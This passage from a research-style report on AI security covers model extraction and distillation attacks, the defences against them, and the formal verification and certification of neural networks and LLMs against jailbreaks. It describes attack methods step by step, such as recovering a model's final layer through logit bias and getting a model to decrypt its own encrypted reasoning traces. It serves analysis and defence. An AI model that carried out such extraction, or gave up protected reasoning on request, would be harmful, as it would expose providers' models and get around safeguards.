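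Returning only "approved" or "refused" makes the attack harder but doesn't prevent it. The attacker starts with one approved and one refused application and keeps halving the gap between them by submitting the midpoint, closing in on the boundary between the two answers. Twenty queries locate a boundary point to one part in a million, and 20 such points determine the boundary, so the attack takes about 400 queries. The attacker then knows whom the bank will approve, but not the probabilities.

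### The last layer of a language model

A neural network has far more parameters and no such simple equations, but part of a large language model proved almost as easy to copy. In 2024, Nicholas Carlini and colleagues recovered the final layer of two OpenAI models, ada and babbage, for less than $20 in queries.

The final layer turns the model's internal signals into a score for each token in the vocabulary:

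z = W · h

Here h is a list of d internal signals, W is a table with one row per token, and z is the list of scores. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens gives 50,000 scores, but they depend on only d signals. If the attacker collects the scores for more than d different prompts, only d of the lists are independent, and the rest are weighted sums of those. Counting the independent lists reveals d, which was 1,024 for ada and 2,048 for babbage. A standard calculation, the singular value decomposition, then gives W multiplied by an unknown d × d matrix. No such attack can determine that matrix, because a model with it built into W and removed from h would give identical answers.

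The providers' interfaces returned probabilities for only a few top tokens, but OpenAI's also let customers raise the score of chosen tokens. The team raised a few tokens at a time until they appeared among the top ones, then subtracted the amount they had added. They also found the value of d for GPT-3.5 Turbo and estimated that recovering its final layer would cost less than $2,000. They advised providers not to offer the two features together, and OpenAI and Google changed their interfaces to make the attack harder. These changes gave honest customers less control over the model's output and less information about it.

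The attack recovers nothing from the layers that produce h, which do most of the work.

### Distillation

A rival who wants a model's abilities doesn't need its parameters. In distillation, a "student" model learns from the answers of a "teacher", as the Frontier Model Forum's *Adversarial Distillation* (2026) explains. The forum is an industry body of large AI developers. The student's training minimises

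−Σ log p_θ(yₜ | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁),

where x is a question, y₁, y₂ and so on are the tokens of the teacher's answer, and p_θ is the probability the student gives to each token. This is ordinary fine-tuning, except that another company's model wrote the examples. The student can have a different size and design, and can be worse than the teacher at most things, as long as it picks up the skill its developer wanted.

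Distillation is also a routine and legitimate technique. CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, notes that the image company Black Forest Labs distilled its premium model into smaller ones and that OpenAI sells customers tools for distillation. The dispute is about whether the developer has given permission. In a memo quoted in The Deep View's *OpenAI, Google sound alarm on model cloning*, OpenAI forbids using its outputs "to create imitation frontier AI models".

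Distillers especially want reasoning traces, the steps a model writes out before its final answer, because a student model learns more from a worked solution than from the answer alone. Most developers therefore hide the full traces from users. Distillers can also train the student by reinforcement learning, using the teacher model to grade the student's own attempts rather than to supply text to imitate.

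### The campaigns that US developers described

In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026), Anthropic accused three Chinese developers of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to conduct more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. It attributed over 13 million of these to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 150,000 to DeepSeek. MiniMax and Moonshot mainly sought Claude's skill in coding and using tools. DeepSeek had Claude grade answers, and asked it to imagine and write out the reasoning behind finished answers.

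Anthropic based the attributions on IP addresses, data attached to the requests, and reports from other companies. Some of Moonshot's request data matched the public profiles of its senior staff. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, nearly half of the campaign's traffic moved to that model within 24 hours. Anthropic has not published the underlying records, so outsiders can't check the attributions.

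According to Just Security, OpenAI similarly told a US House committee that DeepSeek employees had written code to collect answers from US models automatically and had disguised their access through third-party routers. In September, OpenAI described a campaign that had peaked in July. CyberScoop's *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack* (2026) reports that OpenAI saw 16,000 suspicious prompts from 4,000 users on 24 and 25 July. The number of users had reached 15,000 by 28 July, when OpenAI stopped the campaign.

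OpenAI's system gave users reasoning traces in encrypted form. The operators in the July campaign got around the encryption by copying a trace into a new conversation and asking the model to decrypt it and write it out. OpenAI attributed a "core cluster" of the activity to people working for Moonshot but gave no technical evidence, and said it was withholding further information for security reasons.

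A September 2026 advisory from the NSA, CISA and FBI, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns*, adds Alibaba, StepFun and Z.AI to the accused companies. It puts the total at billions of tokens and describes distillation as the core of the companies' development strategy. It also says the Chinese government was probably aware of the campaigns.

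The advisory has at least one problem with dates, because it lists GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025, but they came out in August and September 2025. The error weakens the advisory as evidence of what a particular model learned from another, but it doesn't refute the general accusation, which several companies have made separately. Evidence that a company collected answers also doesn't show how much those answers improved its models. US developers have a commercial interest in a high estimate of that improvement, and Anthropic cites the campaigns to argue for export controls.

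CyberScoop asked Moonshot for comment and printed no reply. Martindale (2026) reported in *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* that the Chinese government threatened "countermeasures" if the United States tried to constrain Chinese AI models.

By mid-October, the US government had not put any Chinese developer on its export blacklist over distillation or issued a comprehensive policy on the practice, according to *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026). A separate Commerce Department rule, which took effect on 19 November, uses licences to limit how much computing on advanced US chips these developers can get from data centres abroad.

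### Rate limits and access controls

The workshop participants proposed rate limits, access controls, noise, decoys and algorithms designed to resist reconnaissance. Rate limits work best against an attacker with few identities. For example, a bank that accepts only five applications per verified person makes the 400-query attack impractical for anyone acting alone.

Limits on queries per account work badly when attackers can open many accounts cheaply. Anthropic's February figures average about 700 exchanges per account, and the July peak at OpenAI averaged four prompts per user. A limit low enough to stop either campaign would make the service useless to ordinary customers.

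Access controls have a similar weakness. Anthropic doesn't sell Claude in China, but resellers do. One reseller ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed the distillers' requests with those of unrelated customers, so banning an account achieved little. Anthropic has since tightened verification for educational accounts and its programmes for security researchers and start-ups, which fraudsters had exploited most, so honest students and small companies now face more checks. Even perfect verification would not stop a distiller from buying records of real customers' conversations, which Martindale says is harder to prevent.

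### Noise

The bank could add random noise to its answers. Suppose it shifts the left side of the loan equation by a random amount that is typically about 0.5. An applicant with a true probability of 50% would then usually see a figure between 38% and 62%, which is a large error for an honest user. An attacker can repeat each query 100 times and average the results, which cuts the typical error to 0.05 and raises the total from 21 queries to 2,100. The bank can prevent simple averaging by giving the same noisy answer to a repeated query, but the attacker can vary each query slightly.

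The 2020 report also suggests differential privacy. This protects individual records but doesn't stop anyone from copying the model's overall behaviour, which is what a competitor wants.

### Detecting patterns and protecting reasoning

A single distillation request often looks harmless. Anthropic gives the example of a prompt asking for expert data analysis with complete reasoning, which any business might send. Such a prompt becomes suspicious when tens of thousands of variations arrive from hundreds of coordinated accounts. The Frontier Model Forum points out that every common method of extracting reasoning also has benign uses, so a provider has to examine many requests together.

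In October, Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) reported that new methods had reduced the data distillers collected by around 90 to 99%. One method stops users from editing earlier parts of a conversation, which distillers had done to draw out reasoning, according to Zhou. Anthropic also separated its models more strictly.

*OpenAI cuts reasoning trace leaks to block model distillation* (O'Shei, 2026) describes similar protections that OpenAI introduced. If a user edits an earlier message, the system deletes the reasoning that followed it. Classifiers also check whether the model is leaking its reasoning through the commands it sends to other software. In OpenAI's internal tests, attempts to extract reasoning from earlier prompts succeeded 54.0% of the time with GPT-6 Astra and 0.2% of the time with GPT-6.2 Astra.

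Anthropic calls its own evidence early, and it can count only the extraction it notices. If a distiller switched to a method Anthropic can't recognise, the defence would appear to have worked. OpenAI's testers knew about every attempt, so its figure doesn't have this problem, but the figure covers only the attacks they tried.

Defenses against extraction also affect honest users. Anthropic's classifiers wrongly flag fewer than 0.1% of requests, but customers may have to pay for a blocked request even though they receive no answer, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic reduces extraction of Claude's reasoning by up to 100 times* (2026). For a service with ten million requests a day, a rate of 0.1% would mean 10,000 wrongly flagged requests daily. O'Shei objects to hiding the reasoning because users pay for it and need to see it to notice when an agent is going wrong.

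Researchers disagree about how much protection hidden reasoning provides. When OpenAI trained student models on coding and defensive security tasks, those that learned from exact reasoning traces did better than those that learned from summaries. But *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning* (Javaheri, Panfilov and colleagues, 2026) found that data easily available from current services improved a student's reasoning as much as stolen traces did, in attacks that followed distillation with reinforcement learning.

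OpenAI's student models also had light reinforcement learning, so the two results may differ because of how much training followed distillation. If so, hiding the traces mainly forces the copier to spend more on computing. Javaheri and colleagues conclude that a defence probably fails if someone can reconstruct even approximate traces from its outputs. They recommend testing every defence against an attacker who continues training after distillation, because earlier tests usually stopped there.

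### Answers that are hard to learn from

A resistant algorithm, in the 2020 report's terms, would give useful answers that make poor training material. *Antidistillation Sampling* (2025) introduced the best-known attempt. When a language model picks its next token, the method favours tokens that would harm a student. *Hiding in Plain Sight* (2026) writes the altered probability as

p̃ = (1/Z) · exp( (1/τ) · log p + λΔ ),

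where p is the teacher's original probability for a token and Δ is an estimate of how much training on that token would worsen a student. The developer chooses λ, the strength of the defence, and τ, the usual setting for randomness. Z makes the probabilities add up to 1.

Suppose τ is 1 and the teacher gives two possible tokens probabilities of 60% and 40%. If λΔ is 0.5 higher for the second token, its probability rises to 52%, and the teacher now picks it more often than the first. To estimate Δ, the developer uses a small stand-in for the student, shifts its parameters slightly in the direction that makes it worse, and checks which tokens become more likely.

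The teacher also gets worse, because it no longer always picks the best token. According to *What Does It Mean to Break a Distillation Defense?* (2026), the method reduced the student's accuracy on a set of school mathematics problems by about 40%, but it also reduced the teacher's by 20%. Few paying customers would accept a drop that large in the teacher's accuracy.

*ADS-C* (2026) avoids this drawback for classifiers. It distorts the probabilities of each answer as far as possible without changing which class comes first. A student trained on the distorted probabilities lost 17.4 percentage points of accuracy on CIFAR-100 and 29.6 on CIFAR-10. However, an attacker can ignore the probabilities and train on the top answers alone. A student trained this way beat the one trained on distorted probabilities by 17.1 points on CIFAR-100 and 29.7 on CIFAR-10, which is roughly the accuracy the defence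 had removed. The distortion also harms honest users who need the probabilities, such as a bank that sends uncertain cases to a human.

An approach that takes fewer resources changes only the style of the answers. *Antidistillation is Cheap* (2026) includes an instruction that makes the model analyse an unrelated subject, such as cooking or meteorology, dismiss it, and then solve the real problem. The user gets a correct answer but has to wait through the digression. A distiller who notices the pattern could use another model to delete the digressions.

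### Deception, watermarks and fingerprints

The September advisory recommends that US developers "subtly alter responses" to suspected distillers. Customers who aren't suspected still get normal answers, but an honest customer suspected by mistake gets worse ones without knowing it. The advisory also acknowledges that distillers test the quality of responses to detect countermeasures. They could, for example, send the same question from several accounts and compare the answers.

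A decoy can expose the attacker without affecting honest users. The bank could set up a second scoring service, with invented rules, that no customer has a reason to use. Anyone who queries it is probably an attacker, and a copy of it is worthless. The decoy fails if the attacker gets access the way ordinary customers do and never sees it.

Watermarks and fingerprints can help a model's owner prove copying, though they don't prevent it either. One common watermark uses a secret key to split the vocabulary in half, differently for each position in the text, and makes the model slightly favour one half. A student model trained on this text can pick up the preference. Suppose a suspected copy writes 1,000 tokens and 560 fall in the favoured halves. By chance, the expected count would be about 500, with a standard deviation of 16, and a count this high would occur only about once in 13,000 tries.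 In 2024, Tom Sander and colleagues detected such traces with high confidence when as little as 5% of a student's training text carried the watermark.

The watermark has little effect on most answers, but it leaves less choice of tokens in code and other text where only one token is right. A distiller can weaken it by having another model rephrase the answers. The watermark also has no effect on a student that learns from the teacher's grades, as DeepSeek's reportedly did, because the student never trains on the teacher's text.

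A fingerprint is a harmless backdoor that the owner plants by training the model to answer a secret, meaningless question with a particular phrase. If a rival's model gives the same answer, its developer almost certainly started from the owner's parameters. A distilled copy usually lacks the fingerprint because the distiller never asks the secret question. Further training can also erase the fingerprint from a stolen copy of the parameters.

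### Preventing extraction or raising its price

A provider can't sell useful answers without revealing the information in them, so it can fully prevent copying only by refusing to serve the attacker. But attackers have repeatedly found others to buy access for them. Defences can still make copying a model cost more than the copy is worth.

If defences cut what each attempt yields by 90%, a distiller needs ten times as many attempts to get the same data, and if they cut it by 99%, a hundred times as many. Suppose harvesting a skill used to cost $1 million and developing it independently costs $50 million. Copying would then cost $10 million after a 90% cut, which is still less than independent development, but $100 million after a 99% cut. Anthropic's range of 90 to 99% is therefore too wide to tell whether its defences make distillation unprofitable.

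Some evidence suggests that defences slow copying. Z.AI missed its planned November release of GLM-5.5, partly because of better safeguards against distillation, according to an unnamed source in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). On 23 November, however, the company released GLM-5.4, which it built on an older model and describes as equal to models about three times its size.

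Public research could supply the missing measurement of how much it costs to gain a given amount of skill by copying a model. A fair test would give the copier many accounts, a budget and reinforcement learning, and would also count the customers that defences wrongly block. Javaheri and colleagues suggest that defences that judge requests in batches could do better than those that protect each answer separately. Companies could detect a campaign spread across several of them only by pooling their records, as the advisory recommends, and they would need a way to do this without exposing their customers' conversations.

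### When the weights are public

Defences that depend on controlling access stop working once a developer publishes a model's parameters, because anyone can then run the model privately, with no rate limit and no one monitoring queries for patterns. The advisory's list of models that Moonshot distilled includes GPT-oss-20b, which OpenAI had released for download. Users can also switch off a watermark that the text-generating software adds, because they control that software. A fingerprint may survive and help the owner enforce a licence.

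Attackers can also find blind spots more easily, because they can use gradients instead of trial and error. Even if a company fine-tunes a public model and keeps the result secret, attackers can practise on the public original, so the secret model is easier to attack than its closed interface suggests. Such a company would be safer assuming that attackers already know its model well, and it should test its defences against white-box attacks.

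## Verifying robustness: proofs, statistical certificates and their limits

A company that attacks its own model and never succeeds has learned only that its own attacks failed. If an attacker may change each of the 3,072 values in a CIFAR-10 photograph by up to 8 steps, there are up to 17³⁰⁷² altered versions, a number with 3,780 digits, and an attack tries a tiny fraction of them. A verifier tries to prove a statement about all of them at once:

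for every δ in S, f_θ(x + δ) = y,

where S is the set of changes the attacker can make and y is the correct label.

A model's true robust accuracy lies between the upper bound set by attacks and the lower bound set by proofs. Proofs give only a lower bound because the model may also be robust on images for which the verifier found no proof.

### From one neuron to a network

Most verifiers calculate the range of values that each number inside the network can take. Suppose a neuron computes ReLU(2x₁ − 3x₂ − 1), where ReLU leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. The attacker can set x₁ anywhere from 0.9 to 1.1 and x₂ anywhere from −0.1 to 0.1. The sum inside the ReLU is lowest when x₁ = 0.9 and x₂ = 0.1, which gives 2 × 0.9 − 3 × 0.1 − 1 = 0.5. It is highest when x₁ = 1.1 and x₂ = −0.1, which gives 2 × 1.1 + 3 × 0.1 − 1 = 1.5. Both results are positive, so the neuron's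 output lies in [0.5, 1.5].

Interval propagation repeats this for every neuron, layer by layer. It is fast, but the ranges soon become too wide. Suppose a second neuron computes ReLU(2x₁ − 3x₂), which lies in [1.5, 2.5], and the next layer subtracts the first neuron from the second. The true difference is always exactly 1. But interval propagation uses only the two ranges and ignores that both neurons depend on the same inputs, so it gives a range from 1.5 − 1.5 = 0 to 2.5 − 0.5 = 2. The next layer starts from this inflated range and usually inflates it further. In a deep network, the final ranges can be too wide to prove anything.

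Better verifiers store each neuron's bounds as linear functions of the inputs, so that shared terms cancel, as they would here. The bounds are still somewhat loose at any ReLU whose input could be positive or negative, because no single straight line describes the ReLU's output over that range.

Branch-and-bound removes that slack by splitting the problem into cases. Suppose part of a network computes ReLU(z) + ReLU(−z) for z between −1 and 1, and the verifier has to prove that the result stays below 1.5. Each term can reach 1, so intervals allow a sum of 2 and the proof fails. The verifier then treats positive and negative z separately. In each case, one term is zero and the other is at most 1, so the sum is at most 1 and the claim holds. If the bound for one case had still been too loose, the verifier would have split that case again at another neuron.

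Each split can double the work. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) verified prototype networks for an aircraft collision-avoidance system with 300 ReLUs each. Splitting on all of them would create 2³⁰⁰ cases, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰. Reluplex avoided most splits because many ReLUs did not matter for the property being checked.

No known method avoids enough of them on every network. Katz and colleagues proved that verification is NP-complete by turning a famous hard problem, 3-SAT, into a question about a network. 3-SAT asks whether some choice of true and false values satisfies a list of conditions such as "A or B or not C". If 1 stands for true and 0 for false, a neuron can check one condition by computing

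1 − ReLU(1 − q₁ − q₂ − q₃),

which is 1 if at least one of the three parts is true and 0 if none is. The network adds up the results for all n conditions, and the total can reach n only if some choice of values satisfies every one. A verifier that could always quickly decide whether the output can reach n would therefore solve 3-SAT quickly too. This is a result about the worst case, so it doesn't say how hard a typical network is to verify.

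### The 2026 verification competition

The best evidence on typical difficulty comes from VNN-COMP, an annual contest for verification software. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports results for 13 tools on 3,373 problems in the main track. That track had 24 sets of problems, up from 16 the year before (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*). The organisers awarded 10 points for a proof or a valid counterexample and deducted 150 for a wrong answer.

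The winner, α,β-CROWN, combines linear bounds with branch-and-bound on graphics processors. It solved 3,164 problems (94%), with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples. Because counterexamples count as solved problems, a high solve rate shows that the tool works well but not that the networks are safe. The table gives its results on seven sets.

| Task | Claim to prove or refute | Parameters per network | Solved by the winner |
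|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft collision advice | The advice follows set rules across ranges of positions and speeds | 13,000 | 186 of 186 |
| Sentence classification | Every point in a box around a sentence's numerical code gets the right label | 4,000 | 1,080 of 1,080 |
| Power grid planning | Predicted settings exceed physical limits by no more than a tolerance | 4,000 to 680,000 | 68 of 69 |
| CIFAR-100 photographs | No small change alters the label | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 160 of 200 |
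| CIFAR-10 photographs, with transformers | No change of up to 1/255 alters the label | 68,000 to 76,000 | 123 of 200 |
| Road signs | No small change alters the label | 0.9 to 1.8 million | 36 of 45 |
| ImageNet photographs | No change to the chosen pixels, from one to all, alters the label | 138 million | 18 of 18 |

For road signs, all 36 solutions were counterexamples, and no tool proved a single sign safe.

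Difficulty depends on more than a network's size. The winner did worst on small transformers, the type of network behind language models, because their calculations are harder to enclose between straight lines than ReLUs are. The 138-million-parameter network was easier partly because some of its problems let the attacker change only one pixel. Even that network has less than a quarter of the parameters of the smallest language model trained in Souly and colleagues' poisoning tests. The designers of several sets left out images that a simple method could verify, so these solve rates don't apply to randomly chosen photographs.

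### Faults in the verifiers

Eight of the 13 tools gave at least one answer that was wrong or lacked a valid counterexample. Agate, an early prototype, gave 955 such answers, which its author blames partly on a late bug in the code that writes out counterexamples. NeuralSAT gave 94 but still finished fourth overall. The winning tool gave one, on a set whose designers had hidden counterexamples that ordinary attacks tend to miss.

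Other faults may have gone unnoticed. ACT, which finished tenth, reported proofs for all 200 transformer problems, while the winner reported 123. No other tool produced a counterexample, so all 200 counted as correct. But the set's designers had removed nearly every image with a known attack, and warn that the set may not expose faulty verifiers. ACT also had ten penalties elsewhere, so its perfect score could reflect a real advance or a bug.

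Many verifiers assume exact arithmetic, but a real network rounds every result, and two computers can round differently. A proof may therefore not hold for the running network when an output is extremely close to the boundary between two labels.

The organisers' long-term goal is for verifiers to output proofs that a separate program can check. Users would then have to trust only the checker, which can be much smaller and simpler than the verifier. This is a good use of public research money, since every developer and regulator could share one checker.

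### What provable networks give up

Developers can train a network to be easier to verify. During training, they calculate bounds on its outputs and penalise the worst result that the bounds allow, in addition to or instead of attacking each image. Konstantin Kaulen of RWTH Aachen University used such a method to train networks for VNN-COMP, and describes them as state of the art. For each limit on changes to an image, the table shows the network with the highest certified accuracy, which is the share of test images that it provably labels correctly. TinyImageNet is a dataset of small photographs in 200 classes.

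| Test | Largest change per colour value | Ordinary accuracy | Certified accuracy | Verifier ran out of time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 2/255 | 83.54% | 66.04% | 6.58% |
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 57.19% | 35.49% | 1.34% |
| TinyImageNet | 1/255 | 41.89% | 28.35% | 4.01% |

The 8/255 network's true robust accuracy lies between 35.49% and 36.83%. The verifier settled all but 1.34% of the images, so better verification software could add very little. The network's weakness is its low accuracy, which results from training it to make proofs possible. RobustBench's best model for the same limit labels 93.68% of ordinary images correctly and withstands every attack tried so far on 73.71%. Most buyers would choose that model unless their application legally requires a proof.

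At 2/255, computing time matters more. One wider network had a certified accuracy of 60.28%, but the verifier ran out of time on another 14.33% of the images. Across six networks and 60,000 images, it timed out on 2,994 after 1,000 seconds each, and these timeouts alone took about 35 days of computing.

### Randomised smoothing

The detailed 2020 report in Vanderbilt University's file listed randomised smoothing as an emerging way to get guarantees. It works on networks of any size because it only runs the network, without needing access to its internals. In the version described in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019), the user makes many copies of an input, adds random noise with standard deviation σ to every value, and takes the network's most common answer.

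Let p be the probability that a noisy copy gets that answer. Then no change δ can alter the answer as long as its length, √(δ₁² + δ₂² + …), is less than

R = σ · Φ⁻¹(p),

where Φ⁻¹(p) is the point on a standard bell curve with a share p of the curve below it. If σ is 0.5 and p is 0.99, Φ⁻¹(p) is 2.33 and the radius R is about 1.16.

The formula holds because an attacker who moves the input moves the whole cloud of noisy copies with it, and the old and new clouds overlap. In the worst case, all the copies that get a different answer lie on the side towards which the attacker moves. A move of length r then leaves the original answer with a probability of

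Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − r/σ),

where Φ(t) is the share of the curve below t. In this example, a move of length 1 leaves at least 63%, and the majority disappears only at 1.16.

With colour values scaled from 0 to 1, a radius of 1.16 covers an equal change to all 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image only up to about 5/255 per value. For a larger ImageNet photograph with 150,528 values, the same radius covers less than 1/255 per value. The guarantee is more useful against an attacker who changes a few values a lot.

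Nobody can calculate p exactly for a large network, so the user estimates it by running the network on many noisy copies of the image. Suppose every copy gets the same answer, and the user accepts a 0.1% risk that the certificate is wrong. With σ at 0.5, 100 runs justify a radius of 0.75, 1,000 runs justify 1.23, and 100,000 runs justify 1.91. Certifying one image at that last radius takes 100,000 times as much computing as an ordinary answer. Answering without a certificate takes far fewer runs, so a developer could certify a sample of images before release and save computing in daily use.

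More noise gives a larger radius for the same p, but it also hides details in the image and lowers p. The main remedy is to remove the noise with an image-generating model before classification. In 2023 Nicholas Carlini and colleagues used this method to certify 71% of ImageNet test images at a radius of 0.5, a record at the time. *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift* (2025) raised certified accuracy on handwritten digits from 89.8% to 92.0% at a radius of 1.25. Yet *Adaptive Diffusion Denoised Smoothing* (2025) concludes, much as the 2020 report did, that smoothing can "only certify against small attacks" and makes the model less accurate on legitimate images.

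The same reasoning can protect more than pixels. For instance, *Certified Robustness to Label-Flipping Attacks via Randomized Smoothing* (2020) uses it to defend against false labels in training data.

### Certificates for language models

A defender can't add small numerical noise to text, but can randomly change or delete parts of a prompt. SmoothLLM randomly changes characters in several copies of a prompt and goes by the majority of the model's answers. Suppose each altered copy independently has a 70% chance of defeating a jailbreak. With 11 copies, the probability that a majority (at least six) defeat it is 92%.

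The certificate's weak point is the assumption behind the 70%. According to *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025), SmoothLLM's certificate assumes that the attacker's text stops working whenever at least k of its characters change, whereas Cohen and colleagues assume nothing about an attack except its size. SmoothLLM's assumption is plausible for the gibberish strings that gradient-based software finds, but a persuasive request in plain English still works after a few typing errors. *Towards Realistic Guarantees* (2025) found that success rates fall gradually as more characters change. It proposes a weaker assumption, under which some attacks still work, with a probability that the defender estimates from known attacks. A new type of attack could make that estimate wrong.

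Deleting words gives a guarantee without such assumptions. Take a prompt of 100 words, and suppose the defender shows the model a random 20 of them each time. If the attacker has replaced d words, the chance that a sample contains none of them is

C(100 − d, 20) / C(100, 20),

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k words from n. For three words, the chance is 51%. The attacker can thus influence at most 49% of the samples, so the majority answer is safe if it had more than about 99.2% of the votes. With four replaced words, the attacker can influence 60%, and no certificate is possible. Showing the model only five words at a time would raise the limit from three to 12, but the model would then have to judge a request of 100 words from five of them.

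Cheng, Yang and colleagues (2026) use a form of this method in *Provable Defense Framework for LLM Jailbreaks via Noise-Augumented Alignment*. They never delete the structural parts of the prompt, and they train the model to work with incomplete text. On Llama 3, this cut the success rate of gradient-based attacks from 84.2% to 1.2%, and the model kept 94.1% of its usefulness on harmless requests. These figures come from tests against particular attacks, though, and the certificate itself covers only a limited number of changed positions.

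Chen, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Towards the Worst-case Robustness of Large Language Models*, made such calculations work for many kinds of random change. They replace the real model with the worst possible model that gives the same results on the original prompt. Finding that model is a knapsack problem, like packing the most valuable items into a bag of limited size. Here the bag's size is the share of safe answers on the original prompt. The worst model gives its safe answers to altered texts that are common for the original prompt but rare for the attacker's version, so it gives few under attack.

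All these certificates assume that the attacker starts from an existing prompt and can change only a limited amount of it. Attackers who write a jailbreak from scratch or plant a page of instructions on a website have no such limit. Certificates also weaken over long conversations. If one allows a 1% chance of failure per turn, the simplest bound allows up to a 30% chance over 30 turns. *Certified Multi-Turn Robustness for LLM Safety via Compositional Bounds and Safety Persistence* (2026) attempts to certify whole conversations.

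For agents, the more useful guarantees concern the software around the model, such as CaMeL's, which hold for planted text of any length.

### A proof covers only what someone wrote down

One rule for the aircraft networks applies when another aircraft is at least 55,947.691 feet away and flying no faster than 60 feet per second, while the network's own aircraft is flying at 1,145 feet per second or more. The score for "clear of conflict" must then be at most 1,500. Engineers can write this rule because each input is a physical quantity with a clear meaning.

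"The car recognises every pedestrian" has no such form, because the inputs are pixels and nobody can define which combinations of pixels show a pedestrian. A complete definition would itself be a perfect pedestrian detector, which the developer could install in the car instead of the network. "Harmful" is even harder to define, because the same chemical instructions may be harmless in a classroom and dangerous elsewhere.

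Verifiers therefore prove substitute properties, typically that the label stays the same within a small distance of one photograph. Such a proof does not cover other photographs, and the proven behaviour can be wrong. A network with a perfect proof at a distance of 8/255 would have to keep the old label even on attacked images that no longer show the original object, like many of the 727 invalid images in Bartoldson and colleagues' test.

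An object-detection task in VNN-COMP checks a reasonable-looking substitute for correct detection that can miss some errors. The network passes if at least one of its boxes still identifies the original object after any permitted change. A car's detector could pass while also reporting a person who isn't there, and the car might brake for no reason.

For the sentence-classification task, the designers rephrased each sentence in many ways, turned each version into 30 numbers, and drew the smallest box containing the results. The proof covers only that box, and a new rephrasing can fall outside it. The winner found counterexamples in 662 of the 1,080 boxes, but a counterexample may not correspond to any sentence a person could write.

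Slides from the Topos Institute (2025) divide a proof about a whole system into three steps. The first proves that the system is safe if the network handles real situations properly, the second connects those situations to the numbers the network receives, and the third proves a property of the network itself. Existing theorem provers can handle the first step and VNN-COMP's tools address the third, but the slides have only question marks for the second. Cordeiro, Daggitt and colleagues (2025) count more than a dozen network verifiers in *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge*, so the third step does not lack tools.

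One partial answer is to model the camera with another network. In another VNN-COMP task, a generator takes a distance and four numbers describing the surroundings and produces a picture of a vehicle ahead. A second network then estimates the distance from the picture. The verifier can prove that the estimate stays close to the true distance over a range of inputs, but the proof covers only pictures the generator can produce, and cameras on real roads also capture scenes it can't.

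### The dispute over guaranteed-safe designs

In 2024, David Dalrymple and colleagues, including Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell and Max Tegmark, proposed building AI systems around proofs from the start. Their design has a mathematical model of the world, a specification of what counts as safe in it, and a verifier that checks the AI against both.

Suppose a large AI model proposes chlorine doses for a town's water, and a small program releases each dose only if it can prove, using a model of the pipes, that the concentration will stay within legal limits. Supporters can point out that nobody has to understand or trust the large model. Even if an attacker hijacks it, the program won't release a dose that fails the check. The proof also covers attacks nobody has invented yet, whereas defences that had only passed tests have repeatedly failed against new attacks.

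Critics reply that the proof covers only the model of the pipes. If the model leaves out a closed valve, or an attacker feeds the program a false chlorine reading, the program can approve a dangerous dose even though its proof is valid. Water pipes are also an easy case, because engineers understand them well. Nobody has a comparable model of how a reader will use an answer or what someone will do with a piece of code. A system allowed to act only when it has a proof would have to refuse most of what people now ask of AI.

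Both arguments are sound, but they apply to different systems. The design suits narrow actions with measurable effects, such as setting a dose or moving a file, but offers little for open conversation.

Another objection to formal proofs used to be that experts needed a great deal of time to write them. AI is removing that obstacle. In *A benchmark for vericoding* (Bursuc, 2025), language models had to write programs along with proofs that the programs met a formal specification. Success rates were 82% in the language Dafny, 44% in Verus and 27% in Lean. On an older Dafny task, the best result rose from 68% to 96% in about a year. These figures date from September 2025, so today's models probably do better.

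A more recent example comes from VNN-COMP, where Vibecheck finished second with 3,108 solved problems and no penalties. Two people at Stony Brook University had the AI agent Claude Code write it in two months, and it beat tools that research groups had developed for years.

Proofs that need little expert labour help most with ordinary software, including the checker in the water example and the interpreter in CaMeL. They help less with the neural network itself, because the main constraint there is computing time and the worst case remains hard no matter who writes the verifier. People also remain responsible for the specification, which the models in Bursuc's tests were given. An AI can draft one, but someone who knows the water system still has to notice that it omits the valve. Public money would therefore be better spent on having such experts write and test specifications than on more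 proofs.

### DARPA's AI Quantified

The US government is also funding work on guarantees that don't require a full specification. DARPA's *Artificial Intelligence Quantified* programme (AIQ) is testing whether mathematics and better measurement can together guarantee what an AI system is able to do and when it will fail. DARPA objects that developers now test AI with the kind of quiz they would give a person, even though a model's answer may change with the wording of the question.

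NJIT's *Artificial Intelligence Quantified (AIQ)* page describes two groups of teams, one developing the theory and the other testing it at scale. In December 2025, the software company Kitware announced a $3.7 million contract to lead the testing. DARPA also works with NIST.

The programme's public descriptions give aims but no guarantees yet. The abstract of Shafto's keynote *Combining theory and benchmarks*, given at the machine-learning conference ICML after AIQ's first year, mentions "promising avenues" but no specific result. If the programme succeeds, buyers could learn how often a model will fail on the questions ordinary users ask. Such a guarantee would not cover attacks, because attackers search for the unusual wording that makes the model fail.

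## Verifying privacy: what a model reveals about its training data

Even if a bank proves that small changes to an application never alter its loan model's answer, the model could still reveal who has borrowed from the bank. Membership inference confirms only that the model trained on a record the attacker already has, while training-data extraction recovers records the attacker has never seen.

### Why models memorise

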